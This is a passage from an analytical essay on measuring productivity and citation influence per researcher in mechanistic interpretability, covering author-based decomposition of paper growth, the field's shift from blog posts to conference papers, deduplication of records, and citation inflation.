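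Workshop papers could fill some of the gaps, but adding them to the conference papers would count some work twice. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers that were also under review for the main NeurIPS conference. The call for the next one, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted. Submissions also vary widely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the announcement of the first academic workshop in the field, invited software, datasets, negative results and position pieces alongside ordinary papers of up to four or eight pages.

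Growth in workshop attendance would also be hard to interpret because a bigger conference has more people who might drop in. The first workshop was at ICML 2024 and the second at NeurIPS 2025, which had twice as many main-programme papers by Khanbayov and Kurban's count.

### A tempting calculation

The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 7.7-fold between 2023 and 2025. The number of FTEs in technical AI safety grew about 1.5-fold, at 21 per cent a year. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that output per researcher rose fivefold in two years, but the second figure covers all of technical AI safety, not just mechanistic interpretability.

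Most of the people in the denominator did not work on the papers in the numerator. About four fifths of McAleese's FTEs are at organisations in other categories, such as evaluations, AI security and agent foundations. University groups with no connection to AI safety also add to the paper count but not to the FTE count.

Counting staff only at the ten interpretability organisations reduces the mismatch, but the result then depends on how those organisations grew. Output per FTE rose 4.1-fold if they were always their present size, or 1.8-fold if they grew linearly. Measuring papers as a share of the conference programme instead of by number lowers the second figure to 1.1. All these estimates still divide papers from everywhere by staff at ten organisations. They also ignore the delay between research and publication, even though the ICLR deadline falls in the year before the conference.

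### Papers equal authors times papers per author

The way to avoid the mismatch is to take both numbers from the same set of papers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, did this for the whole of computer science, starting from a simple identity:

P = A × Q

P is the number of papers in a year, A is the number of different people who wrote them, and Q is the average number of papers per author. The identity holds only if each paper gives out exactly one unit of credit, and Li and colleagues used two rules that ensure this:

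- Under **fractional counting**, each of a paper's n authors receives 1/n of the credit.
- Under **first-author counting**, the person listed first receives all of it, and A becomes the number of different first authors.

Suppose Ana writes one paper alone and another with Ben and Chloe. Under fractional counting, Ana has 1.33 papers and the other two have 0.33 each, which adds up to two papers, or 0.67 per author. On their CVs, Ana would list two papers and Ben and Chloe one each, for a total of four. If teams get bigger, a count based on CVs goes up even when the number of papers per person does not.

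The logarithm of the growth factor in papers (P) is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in authors (A) and in output per author (Q). The share of paper growth that comes from having more authors is therefore the logarithm of author growth divided by the logarithm of paper growth. This share is the reciprocal of the elasticity ln x / ln y, with authors as the measure of headcount. At ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, and the number of distinct authors grew 25.0-fold. Author growth therefore accounts for ln 25.0 / ln 23.9, or 101.4 per cent, of paper growth. The share exceeds 100 per cent because output per author fell.

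Li and colleagues ran the calculation on preprints from arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. They also ran it on papers indexed in DBLP, which covers formally published computer science, and on submissions to ICLR.

| Set of papers | Period | Share from authors, fractional | Share from first authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | 2022 to 2025 | 98.9% | 91.1% |
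| Computer science preprints | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | 107.8% | 99.1% |
| AI preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 102.7% | 97.4% |
| Formal publications (DBLP) | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | 134.0% | 105.1% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | 101.4% | – |

In every row, growth in the number of authors accounts for at least nine tenths of the growth in papers, even though the sources grew at very different rates. Between 2010 and 2023, computer science preprints increased 12.3-fold but formal publications only doubled, partly because more authors started posting preprints of work they would have published anyway. The largest contribution from output per author is 8.9 per cent, for first authors after 2022, when AI writing assistants also spread.

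Larger teams explain why so many researchers feel that everyone is publishing more. Between 2010–12 and 2023–25, the average author of computer science preprints went from 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, a rise of 53 per cent, counting every paper with their name on it, as someone reading CVs would. But the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.64 to 4.75. Fractional output per author, which is papers per author divided by authors per paper, therefore fell by 15 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.50.

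### Newcomers and the average

Average output per researcher can stay flat despite large changes among the researchers it covers. Li and colleagues compared everyone who posted a computer science preprint in 2021 with everyone who did so in 2025. The number of authors almost doubled, from about 156,000 to 309,000, and more than half of the 2021 authors had no preprint in 2025.

| Authors | Number | Average fractional papers, 2021 | Average fractional papers, 2025 |
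|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| First preprint after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – |

Authors who were active in both years increased their output by 41 per cent. Average output across all authors fell by 1 per cent, however, because two thirds of the authors in 2025 were newcomers who produced a third as much.

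The same thing could easily happen in interpretability, which has also grown quickly. If experienced researchers were becoming faster but many students entered the field each year and co-wrote only one paper each, output per author could stay flat or fall. An analyst who saw only the average would miss the improvement, and a funder might conclude that better tools had not helped anyone.

The 41 per cent is not a reliable measure of the change in productivity, however, because it covers only people who stayed in research and were four years further into their careers by 2025, when many have students and collaborators to write with. The gains were also very uneven. Li and colleagues looked separately at researchers who had ranked in the top 5 per cent for first-author papers in 2018 to 2020. Among those still active in both 2021 and 2025, a minority who published much more raised average first-author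 output by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year.

About three quarters of researchers whose first computer science preprint appeared between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. A newcomer to interpretability could likewise be an NLP researcher with ten years of experience, whose first interpretability paper draws more on that experience than on anything the field provided.

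### What the identity leaves out

The identity is exact by definition, so it is useful for bookkeeping, but it doesn't show what causes the number of papers to change. For example, better tools might let a student finish a first paper that they would otherwise have abandoned. The student would then count as a new author, and the calculation would attribute the extra paper to growth in the number of authors, even though the tools had made it possible.

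A related weakness is that A includes only people who published something that year. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 40 of them each publish one single-author paper. The next year, 80 of the same 100 do. Papers per author is one in both years, and growth in the number of authors explains all of the increase in papers, but output per researcher has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. This matters most in a field where many people are still in training or work at companies that keep some of their results private. An FTE count would include them, but no one has a reliable one.

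This means that the proportion of researchers who publish could have risen even if "nearly all growth comes from authors". That statement only shows that the typical published author in computer science isn't producing several times as many papers as before.

### A century of steady output

The result for computer science is not unique to the AI boom. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) counted the papers that each of 41,427 researchers from many disciplines published in the first 15 years of their career. These researchers published their first papers between 1900 and 1998.

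Telling people with similar names apart is the main difficulty in such a study. Fanelli and Larivière included only authors with at least three initials, a combination that two people rarely share. They checked 50 names at random and found no mix-ups in 47. The remaining errors mostly merge two people into one. Such merges become more likely as science grows, so they would create a false rise in productivity rather than hide a real one.

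The number of papers per researcher rose in recent decades, but the number of co-authors rose faster. After adjusting for co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found no increase over the century. Their adjustment was cruder than that of Li and colleagues, because they divided a researcher's total papers by the average number of co-authors instead of splitting each paper separately. First-author papers, which they counted without any division, did not increase either. Researchers who started in 1998 had on average two fewer of them over 15 years than those who started in 1950.

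Some groups were exceptions. Between researchers who started in 1980 and those who started in 1998, first-author papers per person rose from around three to five in chemistry and from four to six in earth and space science, the two disciplines with the lowest initial rates. Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy also began low, and their first-author rates tripled after the 1980s, while rates in the United States, Britain and Germany stayed flat or fell. Output per author in a young field could plausibly also rise for a while from a low base.

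The study can't be repeated for interpretability because the field is less than 15 years old. It also excluded anyone who stopped publishing before the 15 years were up, so it describes people with lasting careers, which many interpretability authors may turn out not to have. Its result still deserves weight as a starting expectation. The adjusted number of papers per researcher did not rise over a century that brought typewriters, photocopiers, computers and the internet, so a claim that it rose fivefold in two years in one area of AI needs very good evidence.

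### Running the calculation for interpretability

The first step would be to define a set of papers. The search terms would need to include the name of the field and the names of methods, such as "activation patching" and "sparse autoencoder", and stay the same for every year from 2020 to 2025. Somebody would also have to read a sample of papers from each year and correct the totals.

The next step would be to match names to people. Li and colleagues did this for hundreds of thousands of authors using public databases of researchers, and cleaning and matching the names reduced the 2025 author count by only 1.4 per cent. Matching a few thousand interpretability authors would take much less work.

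It is harder to decide whether to count people who are only visiting the field. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) assigned an author to a subfield of AI if the subfield's share of that person's preprints was above the average for all AI authors. They applied this rule only to the 18,897 authors, out of 157,856, who had more than five AI preprints. The rule separates regular contributors from visitors reasonably well in an established field. In a field that is five years old, requiring more than five papers would remove almost every newcomer and leave mainly the most productive people. An analyst who excludes visitors must also exclude their share of the credit for each paper, or P will no longer equal A times Q.

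After making those choices, the analyst could calculate A and Q for each year under both counting rules, then compare the same authors over time, as Li and colleagues did. This would be worth doing twice, once for the community that grew up around the circuits work and once for everyone who studies the internals of models. If Q rose in both groups, the result would not depend on how broadly the field is defined.

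Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for mechanistic interpretability. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks papers and authors in five subfields of AI and finds that both grew strongly after 2015, so counting authors by subfield is feasible. The AI figures from Li and colleagues combine eight large categories of preprints, and interpretability is a small part of them.

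Even without the data, the fivefold rise fails a rough check. Suppose the 13 conference papers of 2023 had five authors each, close to the average for computer science preprints, and that 50 different people wrote them. If the number of authors had grown only 1.5-fold by 2025, like the number of safety FTEs, 75 people would have written that year's 100 papers. With five authors per paper, each person would have appeared on nearly seven interpretability papers in one year at some of the most competitive conferences in AI. The average computer science author appears on 2.36 preprints a year across all topics. At that rate, the 100 papers would have had about 210 authors, four times as many as in 2023, and fractional output per author would have risen 1.8-fold at most. Many authors surely had only one such paper, in which case the number of authors grew even more and output per author grew less.

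Anyone could replace these assumptions with real figures. Khanbayov and Kurban have released the topic labels for every paper in their study, and the 140 papers from 2023 to 2025 that they labelled as mechanistic interpretability all have public author lists. The results would be imprecise, with only 13 papers in the first year, and would not go back to 2020. They would also leave out work that never became a conference paper.

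## The move from blog posts to conference papers

Much of the early research in mechanistic interpretability appeared on websites and forums that paper counts usually leave out. Researchers moved to standard academic venues gradually, so a rise in the number of papers may partly reflect a change in where they published.

### Where the work appeared

Chris Olah wrote about neural networks on a personal blog until March 2017, then left it to co-edit Distill, an online machine learning journal known for interactive articles. Distill published *Zoom In* and the rest of the circuits series between March 2020 and April 2021, and stopped taking new articles three months later. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Olah and three others drafted, the volunteer editors wrote that they were burnt out and that authors should self-publish most kinds of article. They planned a one-year break, but the Distill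 home page now lists the journal's years as 2016 to 2021.

By the end of 2021, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic were publishing on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Others posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a major topic, or its sister site for specialists, the Alignment Forum. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the mechanistic community's research before mid-2023 circulated on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and it rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. Many NLP researchers who were already publishing conference papers on model internals did not know this community existed.

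The mechanistic interpretability community began to publish at conferences in 2023. The field held its first academic workshop on 27 July 2024, at ICML in Vienna, and the workshop's site lists 93 accepted papers. The organisers announced it as a "lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. Workshop papers are also a lagging measure of output, because they show when a field gained recognition, and the research may be much older.

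Self-publication has continued alongside the conferences. RSS Parrot's automated relay of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed lists a new Anthropic article from 6 July 2026. Some of the Thread's articles reach arXiv months or years later. Olsson and colleagues published their induction-head article in March 2022, and the arXiv copy dates from September. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which used SAEs to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May 2024 and reached arXiv in May 2026. An analyst who takes dates from arXiv would leave it out of the 2020 to 2025 period.

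### Why researchers stayed off arXiv

Some researchers doubted that they should publish at all. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* whether findings about how neural networks work would speed up the development of powerful AI more than they helped to make it safe. They concluded that the answer depended on the finding. Some readers replied that anyone who really understood a network could also improve it, and one preferred to share results only within a small circle. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* also held that there were reasons to keep some of this research private.

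In favor of publishing, one reader argued that it would help interpretability researchers more than people making AI more capable, because far fewer people worked on interpretability. Another quoted an argument that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them and fix their faults. Nanda thought the field published too little for wider audiences, though perhaps it published too many blog posts.

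Researchers who keep their results private lower measured output per researcher, because they count in the headcount but add nothing to output. If their employer later relaxes its secrecy rules, the measure rises even though nobody is doing more research.

David Krueger's *Publish or perish* urged AI safety researchers to write for existing academic communities. A supporter added that forum writers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would reject their work for duplicating research the writers had never heard of. NLP researchers also complained that interpretability work repeated earlier research, and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote one who joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". But several people who replied to Krueger preferred forums, where comments arrive faster than peer review. One estimated that, for some people and projects, getting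 results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the other work they got done.

An arXiv preprint is a compromise between a blog post and a conference paper, since it needs no peer review and academic search engines will find it. But the moderators turn away work that doesn't look like a research article. They rejected a post by Nanda on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, saying that it was a blog post. One participant in the discussion of Krueger's post suspected that people had converted the rejected posts too hastily, but the moderators also rejected a properly typeset version of Nanda's. The research became a conference paper in 2023.

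### How a change of venue looks like a gain

The move from blog posts to conference papers can make output appear to grow much faster than it did if only papers are counted. In an invented example, a field produces 20 pieces of work in an early year and publishes 5 of them as papers. Some years later it produces 100 pieces and publishes 70 as papers. A database of papers would then show a 14-fold rise, although the amount of work rose only fivefold.

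If the number of researchers rose sixfold over the same period, papers per researcher more than doubled while pieces of work per researcher fell by a sixth. The elasticity ln x / ln y is 1.47 for papers and 0.90 for pieces of work, so the choice of measure determines whether the same research shows output per researcher rising or falling.

The whole discrepancy arises because the share of work that became papers rose from 25 to 70 per cent. That is a factor of 2.8, so a fivefold increase in work appears as a fourteenfold increase in papers. Once the share stabilises, papers and work grow at the same rate again, even if the database still misses some work every year. The bias is therefore worst in comparisons between years before and after the move to papers, which came around 2023 for the mechanistic community. It should be smaller if the field is defined broadly enough to include the NLP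 researchers, who were publishing papers all along.

Khanbayov and Kurban's count of main-conference papers, which covers part of this transition, grew 7.7-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the share of interpretability work that reached those conferences doubled over the same period, the work itself grew 3.8-fold. The doubling is hypothetical, because measuring the actual change would require a count of the work that did not become papers.

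### Counting the same project twice

Adding forums and websites to the count would recover the missing work, but it would also count some projects several times, because a single project can appear as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. The 2024 ICML workshop was "non-archival", which means that papers presented there could still go to a conference afterwards. It accepted papers under review elsewhere, but not those that a conference or journal had already accepted. By 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had dropped that restriction for papers accepted by ICML itself, so the overlap between workshop and conference lists probably grew.

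The early work on transformers also appeared in several forms. In 2021 the Anthropic team recorded a series of talks. The *Transformer Circuit Videos* page describes the thinking in them as "very rough" and notes that the paper by Elhage and colleagues has since superseded the first couple of videos. In a comment on the forum post *Transformer Circuits*, which announced that paper, a team member said that a second paper would cover the rest of the series, mainly the material on induction heads. Counting the arXiv copy of the second paper, these two pieces of research produced at least five records.

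Forum listings also contain posts that only link to work published elsewhere. One *Transformer Circuits* listing includes a July 2022 entry under Joel Burget's name that gives the title of an Anthropic article and links to it. Burget was not one of the article's authors. A program that reads the listing would count the article a second time and add an extra person to the headcount.

Missing posts make a field's output look too small and duplicates make it look too large, but both errors can make its growth look too fast. Suppose that the 20 early pieces in the invented field left 24 records across all channels and the 100 later pieces left 240, because researchers had started submitting the same project to several venues. The number of records would then rise tenfold while the work rose fivefold, even though the count covers every channel. If researchers instead stopped writing forum posts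 once they had a paper, the number of records per project could fall, and the count would then understate growth.

### Datasets that include forum posts

A few projects have counted posts and papers together, but for AI safety as a whole. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 arXiv papers and 49 articles from Distill, among other material. That is about three forum posts for every arXiv paper, which suggests how much a search limited to arXiv would miss. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. The apparent fall in arXiv papers after 2019 in their data was an artefact of how they collected them.

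Volunteers maintain a successor, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, which has between 10,000 and 100,000 items. StampyAI has released the program that collects them, so an analyst could rerun it for interpretability alone. The dataset is a reasonable starting point, but its texts vary widely in kind, and many are not research results.

Later collections either have the same gaps as ordinary databases or have new ones. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that one person assembled in early 2026. That person started with about 350 papers and added others that cited at least three of them, after Claude had checked that they were about AI safety. Forum posts mostly lack the citation records that such a search needs and, as the post notes, are underrepresented. The first public version contained nothing from Distill and lacked two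 Transformer Circuits Thread articles. A former member of the Anthropic team explained that the arXiv copies of those two had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web versions.

An annual review of technical AI safety has covered posts and papers together for several years. Its *Methodology* page for 2025 reports about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, and explains the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It also puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, which over two years explains only a factor of 1.44 in the fourfold rise. If the 20 per cent refers to people, the remaining factor of about 2.8 combines more thorough searching with any rise in output per person, and the two cannot be separated using the totals alone. The reviewers also left out Discord discussions and privately shared documents. Some of the mechanistic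 community's early findings circulated only in this way, so even a very careful count would probably be too low for the first years.

### Merging versions into one unit of work

To avoid both errors, an analyst would have to search every channel and then merge the records that belong to the same project. A workable procedure would be:

1. Collect records from forums, personal sites, Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread, arXiv, workshops and conferences, using the same search terms for every year.
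2. Replace each link post with the work it points to, and ignore the name of the person who posted the link.
3. Group records with matching titles, or with overlapping authors and similar summaries. Check the text for remarks such as "superseded by", and have a person read the doubtful cases.
4. Treat records as one unit if they report the same main result from the same experiments. Start a new unit if a later version adds a substantial new result.
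5. Date each unit from the first version that presents the result with its evidence.
6. Divide one unit of credit among everyone named as an author on any version.
7. Note every channel in which the unit appeared, so that the share published as papers can be calculated for each year.

Under these rules, the five records from Anthropic's early transformer work count as two units, dated December 2021 and March 2022. The videos do not affect the dates, because they were informal talks about unfinished research. A series of posts later combined into one paper would count as a single unit.

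Step 4 involves the most judgement. In May 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team included a short note in *Circuits Updates* (2023) on addressing superposition with dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong. Several of the same people published their well-known SAE paper later that year. One analyst might merge the note with the paper, while another counts them separately. It would be worth having two people merge the same sample independently to see how far their totals differ.

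### Whether a post is worth as much as a paper

Even after merging, the units vary widely in size. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and explains that some are too minor to become papers. But it also describes in detail how the team trained its SAEs, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al.) refers readers to it for the full method. Leaving out such notes would lose some useful work, and giving each one the same weight as *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which has 26 authors, would be at least as misleading.

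One way to compare blog posts with papers is by the working time they take. Issa Rice, who turned a forum post on AI safety theory into an arXiv paper, logged 89 hours on the conversion, and a co-author spent another 20 to 60. The original post had probably taken less than 20 hours to write, although most of the reading and thinking behind it came from an earlier project. Much of the conversion time went into new text, figures and references, which the co-author considered real improvements. Some also went into adopting a scholarly style and fixing the layout, which the co-author didn't think improved the work.

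Distill required a similar effort. In its guidelines, Distill warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours. Its editors spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They usually did not become authors, so counting only authors would miss their work.

Writing papers leaves researchers less time for research. Suppose a project needs 400 hours of research, a post takes 20 hours to write and a paper takes 170. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year could then finish 4.8 projects as posts, or 3.5 as papers. The move to papers would lower the number of projects per researcher by about a quarter, though each project would be better explained and easier to check. Academic incentives may also encourage people to split one project into several papers, which would raise the publication count again.

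Since nobody knows the right exchange rate, an analyst should try several. In the invented field from earlier, with 5 papers and 15 posts in the early year and 70 papers and 30 posts in the later one, the choice of weight decides the result:

| Value of a post, in papers | Early output | Later output | Growth | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 70 | 14-fold | up 133% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 85 | 6.8-fold | up 13% |
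| 0.67 | 15 | 90 | 6-fold | unchanged |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 5-fold | down 17% |

In the invented field, output per researcher rises if a post counts as less than two thirds of a paper and falls if it counts as more. Using the same weight for every year may also be wrong, because researchers in the mechanistic community put even their best results on forums and websites before 2023. Later, they could send their strongest results to conferences and post the smaller ones. If an early post counts as a full paper and a later one as half, the field's output goes from 20 to 85, and output per researcher falls by 29 per cent.

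## Citations and surveys of influence

Citation counts avoid the need to choose weights, since other researchers' references determine how much each piece of work counts. Nobody appears to have published a figure for citations per researcher in mechanistic interpretability. The closest study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), covers a wider field and measures influence per paper. It examines how much "interpretability and analysis" research had influenced NLP, and includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language-processing systems behave or work inside. This scope is broader than even the broad technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, because it includes studies of models' limitations that never examine the internals.

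### A citation graph of 185,384 papers

Mosbach and colleagues started from the papers that ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, published between 2018 and 2023. They then used the Semantic Scholar database to add every paper that cited these or was cited by them. The resulting graph contains 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. The track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period.

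Mosbach and colleagues knew which track each conference paper belonged to. For the other papers, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract, and tested it on 556 papers they had labelled by hand. Every paper the classifier put in the interpretability track belonged there, but it found only 42 per cent of the papers that did. They argue that this makes their positive results conservative. That may be true of some results, but it exaggerates one of the main ones, that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. When the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to its own subfield are counted as citations from outside.

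A check limited to conference papers with a known track also showed that most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. Of 2,283 such citations, 846 (37 per cent) came from other interpretability papers. However, interpretability papers make up only about 7 per cent of the papers with a known track, so they still cite one another at a far higher rate than other papers cite them. The rate also varies widely among other tracks. Interpretability papers received 11.2 per cent of the references in the large language models track, but 1.3 per cent of those in sentiment analysis.

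To compare tracks, Mosbach and colleagues used the Citation Success Index (CSI), the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. Unlike an average, the CSI can't be dominated by a few highly cited papers. For example, if three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 9 citations and three translation papers have 1, 4 and 20, the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs. The CSI for interpretability is therefore 56 per cent, even though the translation papers have the higher average.

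In 2023, interpretability papers had a CSI of 57.1 per cent against machine translation. This is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language models tracks came out ahead of interpretability that year. But the index doesn't account for how many authors each paper has. If interpretability papers had six authors each and translation papers three, interpretability could have the higher CSI and still have less influence per author.

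The study's other measure, betweenness centrality, counts how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers, so a high value suggests that the paper links areas that would otherwise be further apart. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language models track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Centrality was only loosely correlated with citation counts (0.33), so it adds some independent evidence that the subfield matters to NLP as a whole.

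### What other researchers do with the findings

To see how other papers used the findings, two of the researchers coded several groups of papers by theme, using their titles and abstracts. The largest group was 456 papers from outside the subfield that Semantic Scholar's software had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than 33 per cent of them proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias that drew on datasets for measuring stereotypes.

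These are counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. They do not show how often it does, because Mosbach and colleagues selected the 456 papers for being highly influenced. The stereotype datasets count as interpretability only under the study's broad definition.

The evidence from the most famous papers is weaker. Among the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 22 were highly influenced by some interpretability paper and 28 by none, although these papers often cited interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential work in NLP. They also found that other papers cite the leading interpretability papers mostly as background and the leading NLP papers mostly for their methods.

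Two years later, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave a gloomier summary of the same study in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Mosbach is a co-author of both papers. They describe the impact of interpretability as "predominantly conceptual", because most citations do not credit interpretability work with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

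Very little of this evidence concerns mechanistic interpretability specifically. Of the 29 papers that survey respondents named more than once as influences on their work, only five had mechanistic interpretability as a theme. Mechanistic interpretability was also not among the leading themes of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers.

### A survey of 138 people

From March to June 2024, 138 people responded to the survey, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Most agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without findings from interpretability and analysis, but not that it would have been impossible.

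Among respondents who worked in other areas, 60 per cent said that interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65 per cent said that it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said that it did not affect their work. Opinions differed by application, with 72 per cent calling interpretability "very important" for work on bias and 31 per cent considering it unimportant for engineering large language models.

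These answers probably overstate the field's influence, because people who care about interpretability are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. PhD students made up 41 per cent of the sample, which included only five full professors and one practitioner who was not a researcher. A single survey also can't show whether influence is rising. That would require asking the same questions again, preferably of a random sample of conference authors.

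One respondent objected, more importantly for a funder, that the questions covered only whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was more useful than other research the same people could have done. Almost any field would do well on the first question.

### Why citations rise in a growing field

Citations per paper can double without any change in the quality of the papers. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers every year, and each cites ten papers from the year before. Each paper then receives ten citations on average from the next year's papers. If the field instead doubles every year, the next year's 200 papers make 2,000 citations to the same 100 papers, which receive 20 each on average.

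In this simple model, citations per paper equal references per paper multiplied by the field's annual growth factor. With 10 references per paper, a field that doubles every year gets 20 citations per paper and looks twice as influential as a stable field, but its figure stays at 20 each year. The figure rises only if growth speeds up or reference lists get longer.

Growth in mechanistic interpretability sped up between 2023 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 conference papers for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 100 for 2025. If each paper had cited ten from the year before, the average 2023 paper would have received 21 citations within a year and the average 2024 paper 37. Faster growth alone would explain this 78 per cent increase, with no change in quality. Slower growth would have the opposite effect. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the field could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027,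 which would mean annual growth by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. Citations per paper would then drop to between 17 and 22, and the field would appear to have lost influence.

Researchers who study science use the term "citation inflation" for the general problem of citation counts rising over time. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) reports that the total number of citations across the Web of Science grows by about 5.1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the total every 13.6 years. Of that growth, 3.3 points come from more papers and 1.8 from longer reference lists. A follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), reports that the median paper received two citations in its first five years in the 1980s and nine in the 2000s. Longer reference lists add citations even when the number of papers is stable. The journal *Nature* published roughly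 the same number of papers each year, but their average number of references rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

The two causes of citation inflation, more papers and longer reference lists, are probably connected. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) found that growth in the number of articles could explain why reference lists lengthen, and its linear models predict at least five more references per article each decade. At NeurIPS, however, reference lists have recently become shorter. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987, 61 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. If interpretability papers followed the same trend, any inflation in their citations since 2022 came from the growing number of papers.

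*Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to evaluate researchers, warns that citation inflation also distorts comparisons between researchers from different periods. An interpretability researcher who published in 2024 could easily have more citations per paper than an equally influential one who published in 2021.

### Corrections and their side effects

The simplest correction is to count only the citations a paper receives in a fixed window, such as the first two years after publication. Without a fixed window, a count at the end of 2026 would include almost six years of citations for a paper from early 2021 and about one year for a paper from late 2025. However, nobody can complete the two-year count for 2025 papers until the end of 2027. A fixed window also does not correct for inflation, since the 20 citations in the doubling field all arrive within a year.

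*The Memory of Science* (2016) recommends dividing the citations a paper receives in a given year by the number of papers its field published that year. Because one paper can cite another only once, the result is the share of the year's papers that cited it. This share is 10 per cent in both the doubling field, where 20 of the next year's 200 papers cite each first-year paper, and the stable field, where 10 of 100 do.

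This works well for comparing two papers, but when used to measure a field's average influence per paper, it produces a steep and misleading decline in any fast-growing field. The doubling field's 200 second-year papers also receive 20 citations each, but from 400 papers, so their share is only 5 per cent. The share halves every year because each reference list still has ten places for twice as many papers.

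Another common method is to divide each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same year and topic, so a score of 2 means twice the average. If the topic is mechanistic interpretability, the field's average score is 1 in every year by definition, and the method cannot show changes in the field's influence. Detecting those changes requires a larger comparison group, such as all machine learning papers published that year.

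A larger group brings back part of the original problem because its topics grow at different rates. In Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's Web of Science searches, papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" increased 1.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, while papers on "mechanistic interpretability" increased 2.6-fold. If each paper cited ten papers from the previous year on its own topic, an average explainability paper would receive 15 citations and an average mechanistic paper 26. The CSI has the same weakness. Interpretability was the fastest-growing track at ACL and EMNLP, and more than a third of its citations in the check came from its own papers, so part of its advantage over machine translation may reflect growth.

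Counting citations from inside and outside the field separately, for the comparison papers as well, helps because a field cannot raise its outside citations just by publishing more papers that cite one another. This requires knowing the topic of every citing paper, and a classifier like the one in the NLP study would count many inside citations as outside ones. If the term "mechanistic" becomes fashionable and NLP researchers start applying it to their work, their citations will also move from outside to inside even though they cite the same papers as before. Outside citations also undervalue work that only specialists can use, such as a better way of training SAEs, so it makes sense to report both figures.

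None of these corrections covers the blog and forum posts that academic databases leave out. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, includes a map of the field's literature with research blogs added separately. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could miss influential posts, although some survey respondents mentioned such posts.

When a database omits a post, it misses both the citations the post receives and the ones it makes. The database began to record both kinds when the mechanistic community started publishing conference papers in 2023, so recorded citations would have increased even if researchers had relied on one another's work just as much before. To correct the counts for the early years, an analyst would have to search the text of reference lists for the titles and web addresses of known posts, and extract the links from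 the posts themselves.

### From influence per paper to influence per researcher

A workable measure would take all the interpretability papers and posts from one year and count each one's outside citations over the next two years. Dividing by the average for machine learning papers of the same age, counted in the same way, gives each piece of work a normalised score. The authors share the score equally, as in fractional counting. The total, divided by the number of different authors, is the field's influence per researcher:

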